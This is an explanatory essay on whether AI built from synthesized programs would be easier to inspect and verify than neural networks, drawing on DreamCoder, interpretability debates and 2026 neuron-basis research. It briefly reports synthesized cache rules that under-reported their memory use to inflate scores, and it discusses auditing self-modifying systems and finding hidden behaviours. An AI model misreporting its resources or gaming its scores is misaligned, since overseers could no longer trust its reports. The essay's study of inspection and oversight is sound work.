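# Would a general AI built from synthesized programs be safer and easier to inspect?

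## What a program-built AI is and what would have to be shown about it

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program from examples of what it should do, a description, or a formal statement of its required behaviour. Some researchers expect it to lead to general intelligence in the form of a program-built AI, which would hold its knowledge and skills mainly as explicit programs that it finds by search. Most current AI systems instead hold what they have learned in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. People have long experience of reading, testing and proving things about code, and have had much less success doing the same with weights, so some advocates also hope that a program-built AI would be safer.

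### A search small enough to follow by hand

Suppose someone wants a program and supplies two examples of what it should do. It should return 9 for the list [4, 9, 2] and 7 for the list [7, 1, 5, 3]. The language has four operations: `sort` puts a list in ascending order, `reverse` reverses its order, `tail` drops the first item, and `first` returns the first item. A program is a chain of these operations, and it must end in `first` because the answer has to be a single number.

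The simplest search tries every program in order of length. The only one-step program, `first`, returns 4 on the first list, which is wrong. Of the three two-step programs, `sort` then `first` and `reverse` then `first` both return 2, which is also wrong. `tail` then `first` returns 9, which is right, but it wrongly returns 1 on the second list. Of the nine three-step programs, only `sort` then `reverse` then `first` passes both examples. It returns the largest number in the list, which is presumably what the person wanted. If the search had been given only the first example, it would have stopped at `tail` then `first`, which returns the second item, and nothing in the procedure would have detected the error.

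*Synthesizing Loop-Free Programs with Rust and Z3* (Fitzgerald, 2020) describes this same procedure and explains that it does not scale because the number of programs grows exponentially with their size. In the toy language, each extra step triples the number of candidates. With thirty list operations instead of three, there would be about 20 trillion ten-step programs. Researchers therefore prune the candidates. The search model in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) keeps only the shortest of any group of programs that behave alike. For example, `reverse` followed by `sort` always gives the same result as `sort` alone, so the search can discard the longer version and every program it would have built from it. Pruning reduces the number of candidates, but long programs remain hard to reach.

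### Language, search, guide and library

A program-built AI has a library and a guide in addition to the language and the search. The library stores reusable routines that the system builds from its earlier solutions and calls in later ones. The guide is a learned component, usually a neural network, that proposes which programs to try first.

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, put all four parts into one system. DreamCoder is history by the standards of the field, but it remains a good worked example. It runs in a repeating cycle:

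- In the solving phase it takes a batch of tasks, each with a handful of examples, and tries programs in the order that the guide ranks them, keeping the ones that fit.
- In the compressing phase it looks for fragments that recur across its solutions, rewriting the code where that brings a shared fragment to light, and adds the most useful ones to the library as new operations.
- In the training phase the guide learns from past solutions and from invented tasks, which the system makes by assembling library routines at random.

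Sorting a list is an example of how the cycle makes programs easier to find. DreamCoder first learned `filter`, a routine that keeps only the items meeting some condition. It used `filter` to build a routine that finds the largest item, used that to build one for the *n*th largest, and then sorted lists by finding the *n*th largest item for each *n* in turn. The finished program makes five calls to the library, and the search found it in under ten minutes. Without the library, the same program takes 32 calls to the starting operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would need more than 10<sup>72</sup> years to find it.

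They also explain why with a rule of thumb. The difficulty of the search is roughly breadth<sup>depth</sup>, where depth is the length of the program and breadth is the number of plausible choices at each step. The library reduces depth but adds some breadth, since every new routine is one more choice. The guide reduces breadth. In an invented example, ten choices at each of 32 steps make 10<sup>32</sup> programs, while twenty choices at each of five steps make 3.2 million.

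DreamCoder attempted 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H." after seeing "Alan Turing" become "A.T." With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards. From numerical data, it learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities, working out the basics of vector algebra along the way. But a typical run used only 100 to 200 training tasks, all from a single domain. When DreamCoder started with only a minimal subset of 1959 Lisp, it needed about five days on 64 processors to learn twenty introductory programming exercises.

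The company Ndea wants to take the same idea much further. François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, and Mike Knoop, co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched it in January 2025, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the design. Deep learning first extracts reusable abstractions from very large datasets and stores them in one global library. When a new problem arrives, a neural network quickly suggests promising candidates, and a symbolic search assembles library routines into a program for that problem. The system then adds any new abstractions from the solution to the library.

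So the four parts are the same as DreamCoder's, but DreamCoder grew a separate library for each domain, and Ndea's library would have to serve for everything. This is still a plan, and Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists a team of 15. Summify's *François Chollet* gives his odds of success as around 10–15%, and says he guesses that a general AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, operating on a large knowledge base. That source is an automatic summary of a 2026 interview, so it is only a rough guide to his words. A patient reviewer could read 10,000 lines, but the knowledge base is the worry, since most of what the system could do would presumably depend on it.

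### What an inspector can do with code and with weights

*How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares two kinds of learning. A neural network is a parametric function, in effect one enormous formula, and training adjusts its numbers until the outputs fit the data. A synthesized program is a graph of operations from a chosen language, found by combinatorial search. It may need only a few examples, while a network needs a great deal of data, but the search can become enormous.

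Suppose someone trains a small network to return the largest number in a list, as the three-step program does. An inspector who opens the program finds three words with fixed meanings, while the network is a table of decimals. Anyone who knows the language can predict, without running the program, that deleting `reverse` will make it return the smallest number. The network offers no such obvious edit. In *Neurosymbolic Programming*, Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues (2021) consider it nearly impossible to attribute a network's capabilities to specific layers, so retraining is the usual way to change what it does.

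The program's advantage is smaller in testing, because an inspector can run both on a million lists and count the errors. With the program, the inspector can also test `sort` separately, and a fault in it accounts for faults in every program that calls it.

Programs and neural networks differ most in how easily their properties can be proved. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that analysing even simple properties of deep networks is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst cases as the network grows. Chaudhuri adds in a later survey, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, that formal methods tend to be efficient only for programs that are small or that split into separately checkable pieces. Neural networks are neither, and proofs about them have covered only fairly small models.

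This example is a little favorable to the program, because it is three words long and its operations have sensible names. Ellis and colleagues describe the 32-call version of their sorting program as "long and cryptic", although it is also explicit code and does exactly the same job as the five-call version.

### Specifications, proofs and proof checkers

A specification is a formal statement of what a program must or must not do. It can be a set of tests that the program has to pass, or a precondition and a postcondition, which state what must hold before the program runs and after it finishes. It can also be a formula in temporal logic, which constrains the order of events over time. The two examples in the toy problem are a specification, though a weak one. A full version would have the precondition that the list *x* is not empty and the postcondition that the output *m* satisfies

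*m* ∈ *x*, and *y* ≤ *m* for every *y* in *x*.

The specification requires the output to be an item of the list and no item to be larger than the output. If the author omits the first condition, a program that returns the largest number plus one also meets the specification.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a program meets its specification. The proof covers every input that the precondition allows, not only the inputs somebody tested. For the three-step program, the argument is short. `sort` keeps the same items and puts them in ascending order, so the largest comes last. `reverse` brings the last item to the front, and `first` returns it. Each step relies on a fact about one operation, and once someone has proved the fact about `sort`, proofs about later programs that call `sort` can reuse it. This reuse is a large part of why a library looks attractive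 for safety.

A proof checker is a small program that confirms each step of a formal proof. Finding a proof can take great ingenuity or a very long search, but checking one is mechanical, and the checker can be small enough for experts to examine closely. The origin of the proof therefore hardly matters. An untrusted neural network can write it, and if the checker accepts it, the proof is valid. But a checker cannot compare the specification with what anyone intended, so it would certify the "largest plus one" program against the careless specification.

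### Why mixtures are the realistic case

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are neural networks that write programs. They are not program-built, because their knowledge is stored in the weights and the code is their output. But the distinction is not sharp. Chaudhuri counts language-model agents as a form of neurosymbolic program synthesis when they run their own code, analyse it and use the results to write better code.

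In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For an early system, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, then tested them on that puzzle's pairs. Knoop and Chollet report a score of 43%. The language model served as the guide and running the code as the check, but the system had no growing library.

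A network that reasons step by step is not necessarily a program-built AI. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* reproduces Chollet's comments on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Chollet thinks that o3 searches over "programs", but that these are instructions in ordinary language that a language model has to carry out. Nobody can run them directly to see whether they work.

At the other end of the range, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program-search system that Case and Danger built in 2026 with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Combined with a neural solver, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. Neural agents have done far better on this benchmark. According to Summify,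 Chollet describes it as saturated. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

An assessor should therefore expect explicit code with a neural network behind it or inside it. A program with a network inside it can sometimes still be proved safe. Chaudhuri describes programs in which a short symbolic test decides whether to use a symbolic rule or a network's output. The verifier assumes the network could output anything and tries to prove the program safe in every case. If it succeeds, the original program is safe too, even though nobody has understood the network. This works only if the symbolic part can ensure safety by itself, which will not be possible for every task.

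Networks that write the proofs themselves would help, but training material is scarce. The Kempner Institute's *Formal Disco* (November 2026) reports that language models for code, especially open-weight ones, still struggle with programming languages that support formal verification, largely because people have written relatively few verified programs.

### The safety hope and the claims inside it

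The hope is that people would have better ways of finding out what a system does before relying on it, even if its code could do harm. Chaudhuri argues that when a model is a program, interpreting it amounts to reading the code step by step, and that existing software-analysis tools can discover further properties automatically. One of his examples is a program that detects when one laboratory mouse is sniffing another. It classifies the mice as sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations differ little. Its accuracy was 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network, but it gives biologists a rule they can examine and dispute. Case and Danger go further and describe their system's reasoning as entirely human-readable, and suggest that more symbolic AI could be good for AI security.

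Taken as a claim about a general AI, the hope breaks down into at least five claims, which need different evidence:

1. People can read the code. It has to be legible, meaning that a competent person can work out in reasonable time what it does and why, and this has to stay true when the library holds thousands of routines that no human wrote or named.
2. People can prove the code correct. That takes proofs for programs far larger than the toy, and also a specification that captures what its authors meant.
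3. The code comes from a trustworthy source. If the guide is a neural network, the opacity that program synthesis was supposed to remove is still there, in the component that decides which programs the search considers first.
4. The system stays within known bounds as it changes. An audit covers the library as it stood on one day. A system that can also rewrite its own search or learning code may change the very process that the auditors relied on.
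5. The system is free of unwanted goals. Solving the problems that people set is different from choosing and pursuing ends over time, and it is an open question whether a very capable program-built AI would do only the first.

Success on one of these is weak evidence of success on the others. The two-step program that returns the second item of a list is easy to read, came from plain enumeration with no network involved, never changes, and has no goals. A proof checker would confirm that it meets its specification, the single example [4, 9, 2] → 9, but it is still the wrong program for someone who wanted the largest number.

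## Deciding whether explicit code is easier to understand than network weights

### Simulating a whole model and understanding its parts

People who call a model "understandable" can mean different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can hold all of it in mind at once and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Lipton also calls a learning method transparent if people can prove how it will behave. For example, they can prove that training a linear model always settles on a single solution, but they can't prove this for deep networks. An explanation given after the fact is a separate matter, since it may have little to do with the process that produced the decision.

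The three-step program that returns the largest number in a list is both simulatable and decomposable. The 32-call version of DreamCoder's sorting program is harder to classify, because a patient person could run it by hand on a short list but would struggle to say what most of the individual calls are for.

Size complicates simulatability because a huge model may take only a few steps each time it is used. A decision tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can contain more than a million questions, but any one case passes through only 20 of them. A person could check a single decision in minutes but might never finish reading the whole tree. A program-built AI might be similar, with each solution calling only five of many thousands of routines.

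Lipton therefore denies that rule-based systems, decision trees or linear models are inherently interpretable. An unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. People may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but Lipton thinks their estimates would differ by only a few orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited.

For a large system, decomposability is the more realistic hope, and it can be enough to catch a serious fault. Lipton cites a model of pneumonia deaths that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. An inspector who could see the rule and knew that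 one of its inputs meant "asthma" could have objected at once.

### Wentworth's argument about names

That inspector depends on the word "asthma", and John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks such words do most of the explaining in supposedly readable models. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), he discusses models built from logic, probability and causal diagrams, but the argument applies equally to synthesized programs. His example is a standard causal model of a wet pavement. The season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. As a program with invented numbers, where `chance(0.6)` is true 60% of the time, it could look like this:

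```
season    = spring or summer, equally likely
rain      = chance(0.6 if season is spring, else 0.2)
sprinkler = chance(0.1 if season is spring, else 0.7)
wet       = rain or sprinkler
slippery  = chance(0.8 if wet, else 0.05)
```

The pavement is wet with probability 0.64 in spring and 0.76 in summer, which averages 0.70. The chance that it is slippery is therefore 0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 57.5%. Here is the same program with random strings for names:

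```
q7 = a or b, equally likely
xv = chance(0.6 if q7 is a, else 0.2)
m2 = chance(0.1 if q7 is a, else 0.7)
kd = xv or m2
t9 = chance(0.8 if kd, else 0.05)
```

The chance of `t9` is still 57.5%, because the calculation doesn't depend on the names. Wentworth notes that the same structure could describe his sleep. The season would affect the room temperature and how much he exercises, and these would affect how well he sleeps and therefore his productivity the next day. A reader can't tell from the second program whether it describes the pavement or his sleep.

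Wentworth then describes interpreting a model as connecting something inside it to something in the world, as researchers do when they find a neuron that responds reliably to trees. The equivalent task for a symbolic model is to delete its names and work out what each variable stands for from what remains. He thinks this is basically the same problem as interpreting neurons, and that people are no better at solving it. Even if a variable is named "tree", someone still has to check that it tracks trees.

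Names can also mislead. If someone swaps `rain` and `sprinkler` throughout the first program, it runs exactly as before, but a reader will conclude that it rains mostly in summer. Wentworth suggests that deep learning's success may even be lucky, because unlabelled nodes at least make people's ignorance obvious.

He is right about the names, but the scrambled program is much easier to work with than a table of weights. A reader can see that `kd` is true whenever `xv` or `m2` is, and that the other variables affect `t9` only through `kd`. Forcing `kd` to be false would therefore cut the chance of `t9` to 5%.

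The argument is also weaker for symbols that don't refer to anything outside the program. If someone renames `sort` as `zq`, a reader can still learn what it does by reading its definition or running it on a few lists. The same is true of many routines for lists, arithmetic and grids. But the variables in a world model have to stand for things outside the program, such as rain, and a general AI would need most of its knowledge to be in its world model.

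### Byrnes's count of the unlabelled parts

A commenter who works on probabilistic programming, which builds models from programs that include random choices, distinguishes a program's structure from the names in it. In most current systems, people design the space of programs so that every construct means something. For example, one system assembles such constructs into a program that describes a series of measurements over time, and an analyst can read from the program whether the series is periodic, follows a linear trend or changes abruptly. Meaningful names might be added later, since language models can already suggest them for deliberately obscured code.

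Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, agrees with Wentworth about labels but considers the essay's title too strong. He compares the number of unlabelled parameters a task takes with deep learning (*N*) and with a probabilistic program (*M*). If *M* is 5 and *N* is 5,000, the program is obviously easier to understand. If *M* is a trillion and *N* is a quadrillion, basically nobody can understand either. The ratio is a thousand to one in both cases, so it cannot settle the question alone, and *M* must also be small enough for people to work through.

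Byrnes expects a general AI to have billions of unlabelled nodes that it inferred from data, which would make it hard to understand. For a more realistic comparison than a toy model, he imagines an image classifier as either a network with 100 million weights or 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He thinks the code is less inscrutable, but not hugely so.

The code may be easier to understand than that suggests. If identifying each variable took one minute, identifying a million would take about eight working years, or two months for a team of fifty. One minute is optimistic, because the meaning of one nonsense name usually depends on several others, but an organisation could still attempt it. At the same rate, 100 million weights would take more than 800 working years, and a single weight rarely has a meaning to find.

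The commenter also points to large symbolic models that people use and improve, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. These may be too complex for any one person to understand, but they are far more interpretable than a neural network. Byrnes has in mind a program learner that models the whole world, from the usual colour of tyres to which theorem to try on a given kind of mathematics problem. He worries that its model could be a billion times more complicated than the small models with readable structure that program learners have produced.

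Unity is good evidence that size alone does not make code unreadable. But its developers had reason to keep the code tidy because other people would maintain it, and that reason is absent when a search generates the code. The commenter concedes that program synthesis is still at an early stage in producing such models. Measurements of real machine-written code are better evidence than analogies with Unity.

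### Complexity that comes from the world

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that a model's format has little effect on how hard it is to understand. A model that predicts the next word across all human writing has to represent whatever people write about. 1a3orn therefore predicts that any model that matched GPT-4 at this task would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its internal form.

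The essay adds that general intelligence probably requires huge numbers of simple connected units, since neither evolution nor engineers have found another way to produce it. Among known systems of this kind, matrix multiplication is the easiest to study. Its steps happen in a fixed order and anyone can copy the numbers, while brain cells fire at irregular times and the strength of their connections is hard even to measure.

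The failure of other approaches is a reason to doubt that a program-built AI would work, but it doesn't directly affect whether people could read one that did. The prediction about GPT-4 remains untested because no program-built system predicts text that well. The prediction also concerns only the minimum complexity a task requires, and a network can be far more complicated than that, such as one that uses several thousand weights to return the largest number in a list.

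1a3orn compares today's researchers to an astronomer in 1600 who despairs over Tycho Brahe's huge tables of observations, which Kepler would later use to discover his laws. The comparison is fair encouragement for people who study neural networks. But Kepler succeeded by finding short laws that explained the tables, much as advocates of program synthesis hope to do with weights.

### What Legg's theorem implies about legibility

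In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a result that makes the idea of a minimum precise. A predictor is a program that reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each digit before seeing it. It learns the sequence if, from some point on, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity *K* of a sequence or a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that if a predictor *p* can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, then

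*K*(*p*) ≥ *n* − *c*,

where *c* is a constant that depends on the programming language. A predictor that can learn everything up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

The proof constructs a sequence that *p* always predicts wrongly, by running *p* at each step and making the next digit the opposite of its guess. For example, if *p* guesses 0 at the start and afterwards repeats the last digit it saw, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0, .... The program that generates the sequence is *p* with a short instruction to flip each guess, so the sequence's complexity is at most *K*(*p*) + *c*. If *K*(*p*) were smaller than *n* − *c*, this would be one of the sequences that *p* is supposed to learn, which is a contradiction.

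Chollet guesses that a general AI might need fewer than 10,000 lines of code. At 40 characters a line and eight bits a character, 10,000 lines would be 3.2 million bits long. There would be some sequence of about that complexity or less that the code alone could not learn. A system that could learn every sequence up to a much higher complexity would need to hold the extra complexity elsewhere, presumably in its knowledge base. The theorem does not refute Chollet's guess, but it rules out a short program that can learn everything without such a store.

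The theorem does not imply that the predictor must be hard to understand. *K* measures length, which is a poor guide to readability. A dictionary is long but easy to use, while a few lines of terse code can baffle an expert. The theorem applies to both code and neural networks, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

The theorem also doesn't imply that every useful AI must be complex. Its predictor has to learn all sequences up to the given complexity, including one built specifically to defeat it. A system that has to deal only with the patterns in its own surroundings might be much simpler. The theorem does make simulatability doubtful, because a sufficiently general predictor will be too long for anyone to hold in mind, but a long program can still be decomposable.

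### Short learners that grow complicated

Cole Wyeth goes further than Legg's theorem in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), an essay he describes as intuitive speculation with some mathematical support. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. His nearest example is large language models, where a fairly simple training algorithm produces a highly complicated model.

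Wyeth also appeals to compression. A maximally compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a form of compression, a system with very deep knowledge would look like noise to an outsider.

Compression makes code unreadable only at the limit, and it can make code more readable before that point. DreamCoder's library made its sorting program both shorter and clearer, because each repeated fragment became a routine with one job. Programmers also add comments and long names that a maximally compressed program would leave out. The designers of a program-built AI could have it do the same, though this would take more storage. It is unclear how far such a library could be compressed before people could no longer follow it.

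Blum's speedup theorem gives Wyeth weaker support. It shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for any program that solves one, another solves it much faster. According to a commenter on Wyeth's essay, the faster program in the standard construction stores answers in a table instead of computing them, so the program is longer and less orderly. But the theorem concerns specially constructed problems, and ordinary ones may not behave this way.

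Another commenter asks whether the source code of an elegant AI would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If it contained this and everything else worth knowing, the code would be as complicated as the world. Otherwise, it would have to be a learning algorithm that discovers such facts. That algorithm might be short and legible, but so was the one that trained GPT-3, and that didn't make GPT-3's weights legible. For an AI built from synthesized programs to be easy to inspect, the programs it writes about tyres and everything else would have to be legible, as well as the search code that finds them.

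### Neurons after the findings of 2026

The evidence on network weights has changed a lot since Wentworth and Byrnes wrote. A neuron is a unit in a network that computes one number, its activation, from its inputs. Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were a poor unit for human understanding because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones. Researchers therefore trained other models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

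Several groups returned to studying neurons directly in 2026. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's computation can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the units that sparse autoencoders extract. An essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire made the idea widely known in October. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, he now thinks that the neuron that responds to both cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share.

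In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata also reports preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each one a pole. By his estimate, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He thinks many neurons look mixed because they start detecting related things during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls all this a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on which weak activations he ignores and what he counts as one job.

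*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It would seem to mix two topics if one looked only at what activates it. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

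Goodfire's technical follow-up comes closest to the check that Wentworth wanted. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Some neurons still mixed several concepts. The names of routines in a code library usually haven't been tested this way, although engineers could presumably run a similar test on code.

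Byrnes's point about counting applies here too. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Reading a description of each of those neurons in the largest model, at ten seconds per description, would take roughly a hundred eight-hour days for a single token. The largest model may be fairly decomposable, but it is far from simulatable.

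Other researchers doubt that the findings change much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but not a significant update. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Goodfire used and whether its explanations reveal more than reading the prompt would. These questions matter for safety because inspectors care most about unusual inputs, such as malicious prompts.

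The practical results so far are useful but modest. A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Anthropic's interpretability team no longer makes complete decomposition its main focus. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

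An inspector with a description of every part might still not know how the parts behave together. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a network's internal activations to change its behaviour. He trained two that each worked well for one task, but their sum steered the model toward an unrelated task. He built these vectors to show the effect, so it may be rare among a network's own neurons. A programming language fixes how the parts of a program combine, so anyone who understands `sort` and `reverse` can work out what they do in sequence. This is probably code's clearest remaining advantage, but it is weaker when routines change data that other routines use, because the effect of a call then depends on what ran before it.

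## Reading machine-written code as it grows

A programming language fixes how the parts of a program combine, but a reader still has to follow how they work together, and this gets harder as programs grow. The evidence on how well people do this covers programs from control policies of about ten lines to a commercial codebase of 6.5 million lines.

### How to measure legibility

The simplest measures count a program's lines, its branches, or how many levels deep its loops and conditions are nested. Branches matter because a routine with ten independent yes-or-no tests has 1,024 possible paths. These counts are easy to compute but crude. For example, they are the same whether a variable is named `rain` or `xv`.

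Researchers learn more by giving people the code, asking them to predict an output or find a fault, and recording their errors and time. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023) describes user studies as the gold standard. But it reports that nobody had run a systematic one on programmatic policies, which are programs that choose an action in each situation. Researchers usually printed an example and declared it interpretable. The likely reason is that user studies are expensive, because participants have to understand both programming and the application.

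Bashir and colleagues propose a cheaper substitute called LINT, which uses three language models. The explainer describes a program in plain language, without jargon and without going line by line. The verifier checks the description for jargon, and the explainer tries again if there is any. The reconstructor then writes a new program from the description, without seeing the original. For a set of *n* programs, the score is

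LINT = (1/*n*) Σ *B*(*π*, *π*′),

where *π* is an original program, *π*′ is its reconstruction and *B* measures how similarly the two behave, from 0 to 1. The reconstructor gets five attempts at each program and the best one counts.

In a first test on ten simple problems, such as sorting and computing factorials, every ordinary program scored 1. Obfuscated programs for the same problems, all winners of a contest for unreadable code, scored 0. Bashir and colleagues then took 20 policies that a search had synthesized for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, and added lines that didn't change their behaviour. The table gives the average agreement with the original policy.

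| Program compared with the original | Same action | Same match result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction, nothing added | 0.945 | 0.840 |
| Reconstruction after adding 10 useless lines | 0.866 | 0.705 |
| Reconstruction after adding 23 useless lines | 0.732 | 0.490 |
| A different policy picked at random | 0.733 | 0.615 |

With 23 useless lines, the explanation had no value by this measure, because a random policy from the same set matched the original at least as well. However, all three models were GPT-4, and a current model might ignore the useless lines, so the score depends on the reader as well as on the program. Bashir and colleagues also warn developers not to optimize for the score, since the explainer could then start passing on programs in a form that people can't understand.

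An explanation can score highly and still be wrong about why a policy acts as it does. One of the original policies trained workers first because that instruction was in an inner loop. The reconstruction put the instruction in the outer loop and still behaved identically, but only because the player can't do anything else with its resources early in the game. If the game's prices changed, the two policies would probably behave differently.

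### Policies short enough to read whole

Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, synthesized policies that decide which job a factory machine should do next. They outperformed both standard scheduling rules and neural networks on public benchmarks. Here is one of them, with the names of the rules written out:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    pick the job with the most work remaining
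else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    pick the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    pick the job with the shortest processing time
```

The five inputs describe the state of the factory. For example, `AM` is the share of machines that are free, and `ST` measures how evenly the shortest remaining operations are spread. Anyone can work out which job the policy will pick. If all five inputs are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235 and the policy picks the job with the most work remaining. If `ST` rises to 0.7, the first sum drops to −0.133 and the second is 0.307, so the policy switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining, which is nearly the opposite rule.

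In Lipton's terms, this policy is simulatable but only partly decomposable. The inputs and the three rules have clear meanings, but the weight of −1.84 has no explanation in the code. An automatic tuning method picked that value because it scored well.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, had a language model write Python controllers for hot steel rolling, where a mill presses a slab thinner over a series of passes. The best controller is commendably clear. It has sensible variable names, and a metallurgist could check each rule and adjust its thresholds. The part that decides how much to press works roughly like this:

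```
remaining = thickness - target
if 0 < remaining <= limit:
    remove all of it and finish
if remaining < limit:
    be conservative and remove half of it
else:
    choose a reduction based on grain size
```

The conservative rule is dead code, because whenever the remaining thickness is above zero but below the limit, the first rule has already finished the job. A hurried reader would conclude that the controller slows down near the target, which it never does.

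The controller also has a fault that is much harder to see. When it rolled a 100 mm slab towards a target of 2 mm, it reached 5.400015 mm at a point where the reduction limit was 3.4 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm exceeded the limit by 0.000015 mm, so the controller skipped its first two rules and used the third, requesting a reduction of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores reductions below 1 mm, so the controller repeated the same request until the episode ended. It stalled in this way on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs, although it had passed an automated audit with no errors. Reading the controller's code alone could not have revealed the stall, because the stall also depends on the simulator's 1 mm minimum.

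Siboni and colleagues value the readability of their controllers but write that manual inspection "does not scale". A single search produces dozens of candidates, and they had 174 to check, so they used automated tools.

### Why search doesn't reward clarity

Dead code is an old problem in genetic programming, which produces programs by making random changes and keeping the versions that score best. The programs tend to grow without improving, which researchers call bloat.

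The toy language from the first section shows two of the causes. First, long solutions outnumber short ones. Only one three-step program returns the largest number of every non-empty list, but two four-step, five five-step and ten six-step programs do. A search that ignores length will therefore tend to drift towards longer versions. Second, padding protects a program from damage. In `sort`, `reverse`, `first`, there are four ways to swap one of the first two operations for another, and all four break the program. With two pointless `reverse` steps added at the start, there are eight such swaps, and two do no harm. The padded program therefore has more working descendants.

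*EvoSpeak* (2025) cites research on bloat, including work on parsimony pressure, which typically subtracts a penalty for length from a program's score. This makes programs shorter, but not necessarily clearer. A reward for speed doesn't necessarily make them clearer either, and may favour a table of precomputed answers over the rule that generated them. It gives two programs with the same outputs and running time the same score, even if one is much harder to read. Among the steel controllers, the better ones tended to be longer and to trigger slightly more warnings from automated checks.

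Code can also score higher by misreporting the resources it uses. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide what a computer should keep in its cache, a small, fast store of data. Each rule had to report how much extra memory it used. When the researchers read the code, they found that all fifty rules under-reported this figure, which accounted for part of their apparent improvement of 3–5.1% over a simple baseline. The scores had not revealed the problem, but fifty programs were few enough for people to inspect.

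### FunSearch and its successors

FunSearch is the best evidence that search can produce instructive code, though it is now old. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues used it to look for large cap sets. A cap set is a set of points, no three of which lie on a line, where each point is a list of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. People wrote most of the program, and a language model repeatedly rewrote one short function that determines which points to try first.

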